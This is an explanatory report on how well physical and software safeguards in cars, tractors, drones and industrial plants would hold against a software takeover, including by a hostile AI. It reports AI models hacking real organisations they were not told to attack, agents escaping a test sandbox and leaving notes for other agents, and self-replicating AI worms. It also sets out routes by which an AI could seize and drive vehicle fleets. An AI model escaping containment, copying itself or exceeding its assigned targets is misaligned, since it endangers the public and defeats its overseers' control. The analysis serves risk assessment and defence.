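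The 2017 text of UN Regulation 79, the international rules for steering, requires that a driver can overpower lane-keeping with a force of no more than 50 newtons, about the weight of a five-kilogram bag. The Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 90/00* (2018) reproduces this text. In most cars, software enforces the limit. The same motor helps turn the wheels during parking, which takes much more force than lane-keeping, so altered software could probably make it push back much harder. A small motor added to an old tractor's steering wheel is closer to a physical limit, provided that the farmer can hold the wheel against it.

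The 2017 text also did not give general approval to systems that steer using signals from outside the vehicle, partly because of doubts about who would be responsible. This may help explain why carmakers' servers have no steering command that an attacker could use.

Remote parking comes closest to an exception, because it can move a car with nobody inside. The rules limit it to about 10 km/h and to six metres from the person holding the remote control, who must keep pressing it. The remote control can't directly set the steering angle or the acceleration. If the signal drops or somebody opens a door, the car has to stop at once. The door switch is a physical part, but software typically controls how the car responds when a door opens, so someone who rewrote that software could disable the stop.

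On many tractors, a switch under the seat stops the power take-off, the spinning shaft that drives an implement, when the driver stands up. An excavator's lock lever disables the hydraulic controls while the operator climbs in or out. Whether software can override these devices depends on how they are wired, which the operator can't tell from the seat. If the device interrupts the current to a valve, software can't restore it, but altered software can ignore a device that only sends a signal to a control unit.

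A wired emergency stop is the hardest of these devices to defeat from a distance. Pressing the button breaks a circuit, which cuts power to the motors or lets springs close the hydraulic valves. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, requires the stop to override all other commands and stay in force until somebody resets it by hand. Similarly, on heavy trucks with air brakes, springs apply the parking brakes when air pressure is lost. But cutting power isn't always safe, because a drone without power falls. The stop button on a crane's radio controller has no wire to the crane, so it works only if the receiver responds to the stop message or to the loss of signal.

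Watchdog timers offer the least protection against an intruder. A watchdog is a counter that restarts a control unit or switches off its outputs unless the software keeps resetting it, often many times a second. This detects frozen software, but malicious software that keeps running can reset the counter as the original did. Some watchdogs also require the software to return the result of a small calculation, which might catch a careless attacker.

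### A Camry's brakes against its engine

Some of the best measurements of brakes against a runaway engine come from an episode that had nothing to do with hacking. After drivers complained that their Toyotas had accelerated by themselves, American government engineers braked 20 Camrys from 65 mph (105 km/h), both with the throttle closed and with it fully open. A pneumatic ram pressed the pedal with a set force. NHTSA's *Vehicle Characterization and Performance Study of Toyota Camrys* (2011) gives these stopping distances for a 2007 model at 50 pounds of pedal force:

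| | Throttle closed | Throttle fully open |
|---|---|---|
| Brake assistance working | 61 m | 88 m |
| Brake assistance lost | 339 m | The car sped up |

The last result follows from the average decelerations. A car that stops from speed *v* in distance *d* has an average deceleration of *v*²/2*d*. From 29 metres per second, the three stops averaged 6.9, 4.8 and 1.2 metres per second squared. With assistance working, the engine reduced the deceleration by about 2.1. Without assistance, the brakes supplied only 1.2, too little to overcome the engine. These figures are rough because an engine's push varies with speed and gear.

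These cars used engine vacuum to assist the brakes, and the vacuum could not build up again while the throttle was open, so drivers who pumped the brake pedal used it up. When the ram pressed the pedal once and held it with 112 pounds of force or less, starting with full vacuum, every Camry stopped or nearly stopped. In an earlier test, described in NHTSA's *2007 Lexus ES-350 Unintended Acceleration*, stopping a Lexus with a trapped accelerator took more than 150 pounds of force, compared with 30 normally.

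Five of the Camrys also had brake-override software, which closes the throttle if the driver brakes while the accelerator is down. In one test it closed the throttle about 0.4 seconds after the driver braked. The Center for Auto Safety's *The Brakes Will Not Always Overcome the Engine* (2015) reports a similar *Motor Trend* comparison from 60 mph. Full throttle lengthened the stopping distances of a Chevrolet Malibu and a Ford Fusion by 28% and 23%, while three cars with brake override stopped in their usual distance.

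An intruder who had rewritten the engine's software could remove the override, but the driver could still stop the car with the hydraulic brakes. Judging by the 2007 Camry, stopping would take 88 metres instead of 61, and the car could kill somebody in the extra 27 metres.

Electric cars leave the brakes less margin over the motor. At 65 mph, a two-tonne car with a 300-kilowatt motor can accelerate at about 5 metres per second squared, more than twice the Camry's figure, so its driver would have to brake much harder. Brake assistance usually comes from an electric booster. Pumping the pedal won't use up that assistance, but the booster has its own control unit, which an intruder might reach.

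### The attack on a Saudi plant's safety computers

A separate safety computer can do more than a switch because it can check several readings before it acts. An intruder who takes over the main controls doesn't automatically gain control of the safety computer. Chemical plants have relied on such computers for decades. In 2017, attackers took over the ones at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Hart Energy says earlier accounts had identified the plant as Petro Rabigh.

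The plant's safety controllers, a Schneider Electric model called Triconex, were meant to shut equipment down in an emergency, whatever the ordinary controllers commanded. The attackers moved from the company's office network through the plant's control network to the safety system, and installed malware now known as Triton. It gave them complete remote control of that system, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022).

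Bugs in the malware then caused several controllers to detect an anomaly and put the plant into a safe state, and the investigation that followed uncovered the intruders. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* reports two emergency shutdowns and describes the charges against an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute.

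Each controller had three processors that ran the same logic and voted on the result. If one processor's result differed from the other two, the controller took that processor out of service (Dragos, *TRISIS Malware*, 2017). This protects well against a failing chip, but it does nothing if an attacker gives all three processors the same malicious logic.

The controllers also had a physical key switch that allowed changes to the program in one position, called program mode, and blocked them in another. The switch at the Saudi plant was in program mode, and setting it to block changes would probably have stopped the attack. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security has since advised operators to remove the key, lock it away and set an alarm for whenever the switch is in program mode.

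Dragos did not expect the attack to spread easily, because each plant's safety system is set up for its own equipment. Vehicles have less of this protection, since thousands of cars of one model can run identical software. Dragos also thought that shutting a plant down would be much easier than causing physical damage, which takes detailed knowledge of the process and of any other safeguards. In the experiments on cars, stopping a car was likewise much easier than driving it.

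### What the safety standards ask for

Functional-safety standards specify how strong a safeguard must be against electronic faults. Under ISO 26262, which covers road vehicles, engineers list how each function could malfunction, then rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the dangerous situation arises, and how easily the driver could keep control. These ratings give a level from A to D, the strictest, or a category below A that requires only ordinary quality control. Level D typically applies to sudden unwanted steering at speed, and its target is less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours of operation.

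ISO 25119 applies a similar method to tractors and other farm machines, and ISO 19014 does so for earth-moving machines such as excavators. Both have five levels, a to e, and higher levels require more reliable parts, more self-checking and stricter software development.

Failure rates are a poor guide to what an intruder can do, because an intruder does not act at random. Two independent sensors seldom fail at the same moment, but one malicious update can change how the software reads both. Carmakers have a companion standard for attacks, ISO/SAE 21434. John Deere's *Building Digital Security into Autonomous Tractors* describes a risk assessment that covers malicious remote access and informs changes to the tractors' code.

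These methods also rate a fault at a lower level if most drivers could easily handle it, which lets the maker use weaker safeguards. A driverless tractor has no driver to handle faults, so its maker can't simply reuse the ratings from the version with a driver.

Other machines that use AI come under a patchwork of more than 30 safety and security standards, most of them written for predictable systems, according to the World Economic Forum's *AI is interacting with the real world*. It calls for limits enforced by hardware and for mechanical overrides that work independently of the AI.

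### Steering and braking by wire

Carmakers are removing some of the hardware that would survive a software takeover, such as the mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels. With steer-by-wire, the steering wheel sends a signal and motors turn the road wheels. Regulation 79 already allowed steering without a mechanical link in 2017. Tesla's Cybertruck has had steer-by-wire since late 2023, Wheel Front reports, and Mercedes-Benz's *Pioneering spirit reloaded* (2026) announced it as an option for the EQS, a large electric car. The EQS has two signal paths. If both fail, the car can still change direction by steering its rear wheels and braking wheels individually.

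Rear steering and braking individual wheels are sound fallbacks if a wire breaks, but control units run them too, so an intruder could in principle take them over as well. That would probably mean defeating several units, each with its own check on new software. The driver could not physically resist an intruder who managed it, because no shaft connects the steering wheel to the road wheels.

Brakes are changing in the same way. *Concept of an Electromechanical Brake-by-Wire System for Battery-Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes a system in which electric actuators press the pads without any fluid. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R13-H* (2024) records a change to the UN rules to accommodate car brakes that are both controlled and powered electrically. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R13* (2024) shows that a similar change for heavy vehicles passed by 37 votes to none.

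The Italian brake maker Brembo now has Sensify in series production, a system that InsideEVs says removes the physical connection between the pedal and the brakes. Vehicle Service Pros' *Brembo's Sensify Enters Large-Scale Series Production* reports that it is standard on every vehicle in one production programme, that new contracts cover hundreds of thousands of units a year, and that it supports software updates. The Brake Report lists Bosch, ZF and other suppliers with plans for dry systems, which work without hydraulic fluid, between 2025 and 2028.

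In a car with dry brakes, the brake pedal is a sensor, so if malicious software ignored it, pressing it would have no effect. By contrast, the Camry that lost its brake assistance with the throttle closed still stopped, though it took 339 metres. The Sensify brake system controls each wheel's brake independently, which helps if one actuator breaks, but a malicious update might reach all four.

Electric door latches create a similar but smaller problem. The handle or button signals a control unit to open the door. Cars with these latches generally have a mechanical release inside, but a passenger who has never seen it may not find it quickly. An intruder who could only lock the doors might therefore trap some people in a car for a while.

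Zoox's robotaxis have no steering wheel or pedals. Passengers in a driverless taxi can usually ask it to pull over, but the request goes to the driving software, which an intruder might already control.

### Who would use the override, and how quickly?

A driver's override works only if the driver notices in time. The 2017 steering text limits the sideways acceleration that lane-keeping may cause to 3 metres per second squared, and also limits how quickly it may build up. Even within those limits, a car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane could cross the line about a second after the steering went wrong. A surprised driver often needs longer than that to react. The text also lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for up to 15 seconds before the car has to show a warning. At 100 km/h, the car travels more than 400 metres in that time.

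Overrides would therefore prevent few of the first swerves in a sudden attack, though they could stop many cars from travelling much further. Later attacks would be less surprising, and most owners would presumably stop driving a model once news spread that its cars were swerving.

People also have to know that an override exists and how to use it. The Lexus had a button that switched off the engine, but the driver had to hold it down for three seconds while the car was moving. NHTSA's survey of owners found that few knew this, and the manual did not mention the three seconds. Many owners complained that neutral was hard to find on the gear lever. Edmunds reports that NASA thought the most likely cause of the Toyota incidents was drivers pressing the accelerator when they meant to brake.

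In the Camrys NHTSA tested, the gear lever had a mechanical link to the gearbox. Many newer cars have an electronic selector, so shifting into neutral may also work only if software carries out the command.

Unlike an ordinary parked car, a driverless machine can drive itself away, often with nobody aboard to use a steering wheel or hydraulic pedal. The remaining ways to stop it are a remote stop, which the intruder may have disabled, and a stop button on the outside. Pressing that button on a runaway tractor would be dangerous, because someone would have to walk up to it while it was moving. If nobody stops it, the tractor will run until something blocks it or it runs out of fuel.

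### RAND's proposed limits and what they would cost

Vermeer and colleagues suggest limiting what robots can do, so that an intruder gains less by seizing one. Their RAND paper lists nine example policies for mobile robots, among which they count driverless cars and drones. They admit that almost every restriction would have an economic cost.

One policy is to cap speed, range of motion and torque (turning force). A gardening robot could move slowly enough not to hurt anyone it bumped into, and a care robot could have a weak grip. A cap protects best if it is physical, such as a small motor or a low gear, because an intruder can delete a cap set in software. The policy suits a vacuum cleaner but hardly suits an excavator, whose work requires great force.

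Another policy would allow software updates only while a robot is at rest and plugged into an authorised charging station. Vermeer and colleagues count fast repairs among the benefits, because a robot would pick up urgent fixes when it charged. That is reasonable for a warehouse robot that charges every day. But a diesel tractor doesn't need to plug in, and a petrol car might wait months for its next garage visit, so under this policy both would get security fixes more slowly than they could over the air.

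The rule would also slow the spread of malicious and faulty updates. The update that cut the power of Stellantis' hybrids would have reached fewer cars before the company noticed. However, the rule would delay fixes too, so if criminals were already using a flaw, cars would be exposed for longer. It also would not stop someone who had stolen the signing key and could get a malicious update onto the charging stations. A key switch like the one on the Triconex controllers would add some protection, since a person would have to turn it before each update. But many people would probably turn it without asking what the update contained.

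Vermeer and colleagues would also ban wireless reception except from authorised controllers, though passengers could have their own connections if these were separate from the vehicle's systems. Read literally, the ban would block the satellite positioning that automatic tractors depend on and prevent owners from unlocking their cars by phone.

The proposal would pair the ban with an encrypted channel through which authorised people could steer a malfunctioning or hijacked robot away from danger. This could save lives when a single machine goes wrong. But it would also add remote driving to machines that don't have it now, and anyone who stole the controllers' credentials might be able to drive every machine with the channel.

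Some of the other proposals rely on radio signals. Transmitters around a refinery could signal drones to keep away, shutdown receivers could send robots to a safe place, and beacons would broadcast each robot's position and status. However, someone who forged a shutdown signal might stop a whole fleet, and a drone with rewritten software could keep flying despite the signals to keep away. A receiver that cut the motors directly would be harder to defeat, but if used over a crowd, it would drop the drone on people.

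One policy would keep AGI out of the software that controls robots and use narrower AI instead. Another would forbid AGI to write or install such software without direct human authorisation and supervision. The second policy would make it harder for a misaligned AI to get into a fleet by working on its code, but it would slow development and require paying people who can understand what they are approving.

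Vermeer and colleagues also borrow a more general principle from computer security: leave out any function a machine doesn't need. For cars, this would be a reason to omit remote access to the brakes. It wouldn't rule out steer-by-wire, which has uses such as making parking easier and filtering out vibration. A maker could still fit a by-wire car with a hard-wired switch that cuts power to the drive motor. The switch would be cheap, but a child would eventually press one while the car was on a motorway.

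## Tests of whether AI systems can break in and operate machines

People planned and led the attacks described so far, even when an AI did some of the searching. An AI acting alone would have to find flaws, exploit them on many different machines, and direct the machines it took over. Researchers tested all three abilities in 2026, but separately, and mostly on ordinary computers or in simulators.

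### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. Anthropic warned the model had found tens of thousands of bugs across nearly every operating system, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). Early users of Mythos and a similar OpenAI model said people still had to direct the work and check the results.

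Two months later, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review separates finding a flaw from writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of one. An attacker needs both. For exploits, Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The uncertainty range is 3 to 13 months, so the model is ahead of the trend even at the low end.

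Epoch was less sure about finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million of computing credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. In curl, a heavily checked code library for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

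Curl is an unusually hard test because other AI tools had already searched it for flaws. Most vehicle software has probably had much less scrutiny, so whether Mythos finds more flaws than earlier models may not matter much for cars. One carmaker's administrator password, for example, was "admin", which an attacker could guess without a frontier model.

Epoch's index includes benchmarks that cover web applications, a browser's JavaScript engine, the Linux kernel and cryptocurrency contracts, but none devoted to vehicles, drones or robots. Some of the skill these benchmarks measure should carry over to vehicles, since many entertainment systems and telematics units run Linux, but brake and steering units usually run more specialised software. The nearest tests are the AI-assisted searches of drone autopilots and consumer robots described earlier.

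The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models could carry out a whole attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. The test closest to physical machinery is AISI's Cooling Tower simulation, which represents an industrial control system. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Epoch AI, and no other model had completed it.

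The simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The technology journalist Tom Quinn reports that AISI therefore could not tell whether Mythos could attack a well-defended system. A carmaker's server may or may not be well defended.

### Programs that copy themselves

An attacker who has broken into one machine may find that the next has a different chip or operating system. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested how well AI models handle such differences. They were studying a possible kind of malware that would carry an AI model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from device to device and run the model on the devices it infected.

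Researchers first tested whether cheap household devices could run a useful model. They networked 15 unbranded Android TV boxes, costing about $55 each, and spread a model with 26 billion parameters across them. It produced 0.39 tokens, or word fragments, a second. At that speed, a ten-token instruction takes about 26 seconds, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels more than 350 metres in that time.

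In another experiment, a model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware, which ranged from small developer boards to Macs. Volny's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* gives set-up times of 28 to 51 hours for the smaller model and 71 to 150 hours for a larger one. Because set-up takes this long, Zhou and Freeman expect such an infection to take days to double. The success rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% when each copy left notes for its successors.

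The only complete run took place on eight simulated Android devices in Google's cloud. The attacking model had to find a device, transfer files to it, get an AI model running on it and repeat the process from there. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. But the researchers had left the devices without password protection, according to Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*, so the model had little security to overcome.

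GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and would not fit on the devices, so instead of copying itself, it stayed on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. The models that could carry out the whole sequence were too big for household gadgets. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate.

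On larger computers, models have copied themselves in full. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, had the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen 3.6 hack its way from a server in the United States to others in Canada, Finland and India, with each move taking about 50 minutes. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the success rate of the best models rose from 6% to 81% in a year. Euronews (2026) notes that the servers were intentionally vulnerable. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* called the work a series of "fairly standard cybersecurity intrusion tasks". That is probably right, but many damaging attacks consist of standard tasks.

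A research team also built a worm that ran on the machines it infected and worked out a new attack for each target. They released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 servers, Windows computers and household-type devices, each with at least one known flaw. In seven days it broke into an average of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, according to The Executive Brief's *Free AI models can now write worms that spread through enterprise networks*. It took about five days to reach half the network. A security team monitoring the network would have a good chance of noticing the worm in that time.

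An AI could control a car without copying itself into it, by sending commands from a server through the maker's systems, as Shah and Curry did from their own computers. Copying itself would help it more with keeping control, because a company can shut down one data centre but nobody can quickly switch off two million TV boxes. A criminal network called Kimwolf has already infected about that many devices.

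An AI's attempt to copy itself into a vehicle would be slow and easy to spot. Compressed to four bits per parameter, a model the size of Qwen 3.6 takes up about 14 gigabytes, which would take an hour and a half to download over a 20-megabit-per-second mobile connection. Giuseppe Serio, an executive at the vehicle security company Upstream, says in Tom's Guide's *A cyber compromise could potentially translate into unsafe physical behavior* that a model running on a driverless car's computer would take processing power from the driving software. The car might then detect obstacles late or stop altogether, which would disrupt it without giving the AI control.

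The result on eight types of hardware is the more worrying one for vehicles, because adapting an attack from one car model to the next has always taken researchers a lot of time. But an AI installing AI software on a Mac can follow public instructions, and there are none for the messages that turn a particular car's steering wheel. No published test seems to have given an AI an unfamiliar car and asked it to work out those messages.

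### Hacking the wrong targets

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its AI models had hacked three real organisations that nobody had told them to attack, according to *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026). The models, which included Mythos 5, were taking hacking tests before their release. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026).

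People had set these models a hacking exercise, so the incidents are weak evidence that an AI would start hacking on its own initiative. They are better evidence that a model can get into a stranger's systems without a person choosing the target or noticing at the time. Anthropic found the three cases only when it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs. Those figures may understate the rate, because it is not clear how many of the runs could have reached the internet. Anthropic has since published an assessment of four such incidents.

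OpenAI had disclosed a similar case a few days before. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* identifies the victim as Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It reports that OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox, an isolated test environment, and left notes for other agents. None of these incidents is known to have involved a vehicle. But a fleet server is on the internet like any other company system, and a model that gets out of its test environment could come across one.

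### Flying a simulated drone

A language model is too slow to correct a drone's rotors many times a second, but it can write a program that does. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026) tested this ability. Each model wrote flight software for a small simulated drone with a camera, flying in wind, and could revise the software after each launch. In the main test, the drone had no satellite positioning and had to reach a vehicle that was in its camera's view at the start. The table shows the share of launches in which the drone hit the vehicle.

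| Vehicle | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked and brightly coloured | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
| Moving at road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 1.6% | 0% |
| All nine settings together | 20% | 13% | 10% | 1.6% | 0.7% |

All the models are Anthropic's except Kimi K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. Almost nothing worked when the vehicle was camouflaged, dodged the drone or stood among decoys. Opus 5 was the only model to write its own small physics simulation and test its software in it before launching. This kind of testing would help an AI that had just taken over someone else's drones, since crashing many of them for practice would draw attention.

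The models also had to fly a route to a set destination. With a good satellite signal, all but Sonnet 5 typically stopped within a metre or two of the destination. When the signal cut out, Opus 5 ended about a third of its flights within five metres of it, and the others did worse. No model performed well when given a false signal that drifted slowly away from the true position. Interfering with satellite navigation would therefore be a fairly good defence against software of this kind, but it would also disrupt everyone else nearby who relies on satellite navigation.

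Anthropic regards these scores as a lower bound, because the models had no internet access, ready-made software or human help. That is fair for the task it set, but many commercial drones would be harder to hijack because they check the signature on new software, while the simulated drone ran whatever the model wrote. The simulated scenes were also visually much simpler than a real street.

Commercial drones already hold themselves steady and follow routes, so for many purposes an AI with the operator's login could hijack one without any programming. It would only have to enter coordinates, which any current model can do.

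Tests of ground robots are older. In 2025 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had language models direct a robot vacuum cleaner on household errands such as delivering butter. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, while people using the same robot completed 95%. In an Anthropic experiment that year, two teams of staff who weren't robotics experts tried to program a robot dog. The team that could use Claude finished seven of eight tasks, and the team without it finished six. Today's models would surely do better at both, but driving would require them to respond to traffic in real time, whereas a robot delivering butter can stop and wait for the model's next instruction. The prompt attacks on robots tested whether a model would obey a harmful request, not how well it could drive.

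### A driver for every car

Suppose an AI has got past every check in 1,000 ordinary cars and can work their steering, brakes and accelerators from a server, but still needs to see where they are going. If each car sends four camera views at 4 megabits a second each (an illustrative figure), the fleet uploads 16 gigabits a second over mobile networks designed mainly for downloads. Many cars could not send this video, because their driver-aid cameras have no way of passing it live to the modem. The server would also have to interpret the video and reply to all 1,000 cars within a fraction of a second, over connections whose delays already make remote driving risky for people.

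The AI would also need a lot of computing power. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* reports an estimate by Zhou and Freeman for two million hijacked household devices, the size of the Kimwolf network. Together, the devices could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model, with as much computing power as 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre processors. If one H100 could drive one car, the network could drive 40 cars only if its devices could share the work without delay, which they can't because they are scattered across homes around the world. An AI that controlled a data centre would have enough processors but would be much easier to find and switch off.

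A driverless car avoids nearly all of these problems because its own software does the driving. An intruder who could change its destination would need to send only a few bytes, and directing 1,000 cars would take hardly more effort than directing one. The cars could fill the streets around a hospital without any change to their driving software.

But that driving software would still brake for pedestrians and wait at red lights. To make the cars ram something, the intruder would have to rewrite part of the program and get it past the signature checks. The new version would also have to work, and an AI would have no test track to try it on. Even a carmaker can get an update wrong, as Stellantis did.

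Some privately owned cars fall between these cases. A Tesla with the company's Full Self-Driving software steers, accelerates and brakes in city traffic while the owner supervises. An intruder who took over that software could use it to drive each car, but the owner could grab the wheel unless the car was parked and empty. For a hostile AI, such cars are a much better target than the ordinary cars that researchers have mostly studied.

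Nobody has published a test in which an AI breaks into a real vehicle, works out how its controls respond and then drives it, let alone one with many vehicles and people trying to take them back. Scores for the separate steps can't simply be multiplied to estimate an AI's chance of completing them all, because they come from different models working on different systems. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* uses experts' judgements to turn test results into estimates of risk. It covers worms in general, not vehicles, and describes all its estimates as highly uncertain because the group of experts was small and the evidence fragmentary.

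### Faster searches and slow repairs

A model that can find flaws for attackers can also find them for manufacturers. Anthropic at first limited Mythos Preview to defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Among Anthropic's partners, the security company Palo Alto Networks gave the most enthusiastic account. According to Epoch AI, it got the equivalent of a year's attack testing from frontier models in under three weeks. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* names Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia among the programme's initial members, but no maker of cars, tractors or drones.

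Keeping the best models from attackers only delays them. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that GLM-5.2 has matched Mythos at finding bugs, and anyone can run GLM-5.2 without a company monitoring their use. One security specialist quoted there expects cheap attack tools to do the most harm to industrial and building systems, because owners often don't know which systems they have and seldom patch them.

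Manufacturers have a large advantage because they can search their own source code before they sell anything. If an AI finds a flaw in a brake unit's software a year before launch, an engineer can fix it in a few days. Fixing it can take far longer once a million cars on the road have it. Suppose AI cuts the time needed to find the flaw from a year to a week for both attackers and manufacturers. An attacker might be ready within a month, while a manufacturer as slow as Volkswagen was with the ID.4 would need 18 months to begin sending out the fix.

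Fleet servers are much quicker to fix than vehicles, so if makers use AI to search for security flaws, the servers could become safer even as older vehicles become easier to attack. Overall, that would help defend against an AI with no body, which needs the servers to reach many machines from far away.

Some machines will never get a security fix. The security expert Bruce Schneier told Scripps News that the way to patch a home router is to throw it away and buy a new one, but no one will do that with a combine harvester. Network companies can help protect such machines. NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* reports that after the Mirai worm infected home devices in 2016, internet providers that quarantined and notified infected customers cleared 92% of infections within 14 days, compared with 74% where customers got no notice. A phone company could also cut off an infected tractor. The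 farmer would lose maps and remote diagnostics but could keep ploughing.

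## Estimates of what a mass seizure could do

Nobody has seized thousands of vehicles at once, so estimates of the damage have to come from simulations and arithmetic. The best-known simulation covers the easiest kind of attack, in which hackers only make cars stop. In *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (2019), Vivek, Yanni and colleagues calculated how many cars in Manhattan would have to stop at the same time before people could no longer cross the city.

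### Stalled cars in Manhattan

They first simulated traffic on a straight three-lane road, using standard rules for how drivers follow each other and change lanes, and stopped randomly chosen cars in place. Other drivers could steer around them. Traffic came to a complete halt in about 85% of the runs, but that figure mostly reflects the cases they tried, which went as far as stopping every car on the road. A more useful finding is that traffic either kept moving slowly or stopped altogether, with little in between. The outcome depended on the number of stalled cars per kilometre, and hardly at all on the number of other cars.

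A road closes when stalled cars happen to line up across all its lanes, with gaps too small for another car to weave through. Physicists call the sudden appearance of such a barrier percolation. For a road of length L with n lanes and ρ stalled cars per kilometre in each lane, the chance P that it closes is:

q = (s/L)(2 − s/L)

P = 1 − (1 − q^(n−1))^((ρL)^n)

Here s is 14 metres, the distance within which two stalled cars in neighbouring lanes leave no room to pass between them, and q is the chance that two randomly placed cars are that close. A barrier across n lanes needs one such pair between each two neighbouring lanes, or n − 1 pairs in all, and there are about (ρL)^n ways to pick one stalled car from each lane. On a one-kilometre road with six stalled cars in each lane, the formula gives a 64% chance of closure with two lanes and 15% with three. The formula matched the simulations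 closely, and it also matched recordings of real American drivers in which the researchers "stopped" cars at random.

They then took a street map of Manhattan, closed each street with the probability that the formula gave, and checked which junctions drivers could still reach from one another. Below 10 stalled cars per kilometre of lane, people could reach a hospital or fire station from nearly anywhere. At about 13, the street network split into disconnected parts, and beyond that point access to hospitals and fire stations fell sharply. At 20, almost every street was blocked.

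Thirteen cars per kilometre is about 10% of what Manhattan's roads can hold bumper to bumper, or about 30% of the cars on them in moderate traffic. A smaller share is enough at rush hour. Georgia Tech's own summary, *Hackers Could Use Connected Cars to Gridlock Whole Cities* (2019), gives that share as 20% for a total freeze and 10% for enough obstruction to delay emergency vehicles.

The four largest carmakers each accounted for about 10% of vehicles registered in New York State. Vivek and colleagues estimated that if hackers stopped all of one maker's cars at rush hour, the chance of citywide disruption would be above 40%, and with two makers' cars it would be above 95%. If connected cars were divided among 20 separate networks, an attack on one network would have less than a 10% chance of splitting the city into disconnected parts.

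Peter Yunker, who co-led the study, thought that a real attack would need even fewer cars, because the model ignored queues that spill into other streets. Georgia Tech also mentions panic, people on foot in the road, and hackers who choose where cars stop. All of these would make matters worse, but the model also leaves out things that would help. Drivers can often put a dead car in neutral and push it to the kerb, and police can clear one lane for ambulances. The formula also gives the odd result that any stalled car in the city closes every one-lane street. The true threshold could therefore be higher or lower than 13. The city map shows only the moments after an attack, not how long the jam would last.

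### Jams that spread

The finding about single roads doesn't seem to depend much on the details of how simulated drivers behave. *Collective behavior and emergent risks* (2017), a forerunner of the Manhattan study, found the same sudden blockage with a second, simpler traffic model.

*Quantifying Urban Road Network Vulnerability and Resilience to Attacks* (Vivek, 2020) added the queues that the Manhattan map left out. On a simulated grid of 80 roads, closing one road immediately affected about 6% of trips. The queue then spread to neighbouring roads until the whole grid was full. Vivek applied the same reasoning to Boston, using phone records of journeys between 7:30 and 8:30 in the morning. About 10% of the fastest routes passed through a single junction, and almost 80% passed through the most important 5% of junctions. Half of Boston's road space filled with stationary cars in two to four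 hours, depending on how many junctions the attack closed at the start. Closing more than 5% of the junctions did not speed this up.

Those times are probably close to the worst case. The calculation assumes that cars keep entering the city at the rush-hour rate for as long as the jam grows, and that drivers whose fastest route is blocked join the queue. Many real drivers would hear about the jam and take a longer route or stay at home. But the Boston result suggests that the position of the cars can matter more than their number. Someone who can drive the cars, not just stop them, can send them to the right junctions instead of relying on enough of them being there already.

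Other simulations deal with attacks that people might not notice. Bykov (2022), in *Impact of counteracting vehicles on the characteristics of a smart city*, modelled cars that secretly obstruct others. The obstructing cars reduced flow mainly in medium traffic and made almost no difference on an open road or in an existing jam. *Compromised ACC vehicles can degrade current mixed-autonomy traffic performance while remaining stealthy* (2021) simulated 100 minutes of attacks on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set gap to the car in front, on a stretch of American freeway that carries over 100,000 vehicles a day. The attacks slowed traffic without stopping any cars, though the effect was unclear in heavy congestion. Attacks like these could considerably delay a city's traffic over several months, but they would give an AI hardly any physical power.

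### Counting the machines

Even the number of connected cars is uncertain. The research firm Berg Insight put it at 338 million worldwide at the end of 2025, according to Fleetpoint's *Connected car installed base to reach 583 million by 2030*. Another firm, Omdia, estimated 473.7 million connected vehicles for the same year, 40% more, as Cyprus Mail's *Connected vehicle market to surpass 1 billion units despite upcoming network hurdles* (2026) reports. Some of the gap may come from what each firm counts as connected. Berg found that 83% of new cars had a built-in connection in 2025, so the total should keep growing. However, Omdia warns that phone companies will start closing their 4G networks in 2030, which could leave some cars with no network through which their makers or an intruder could reach them.

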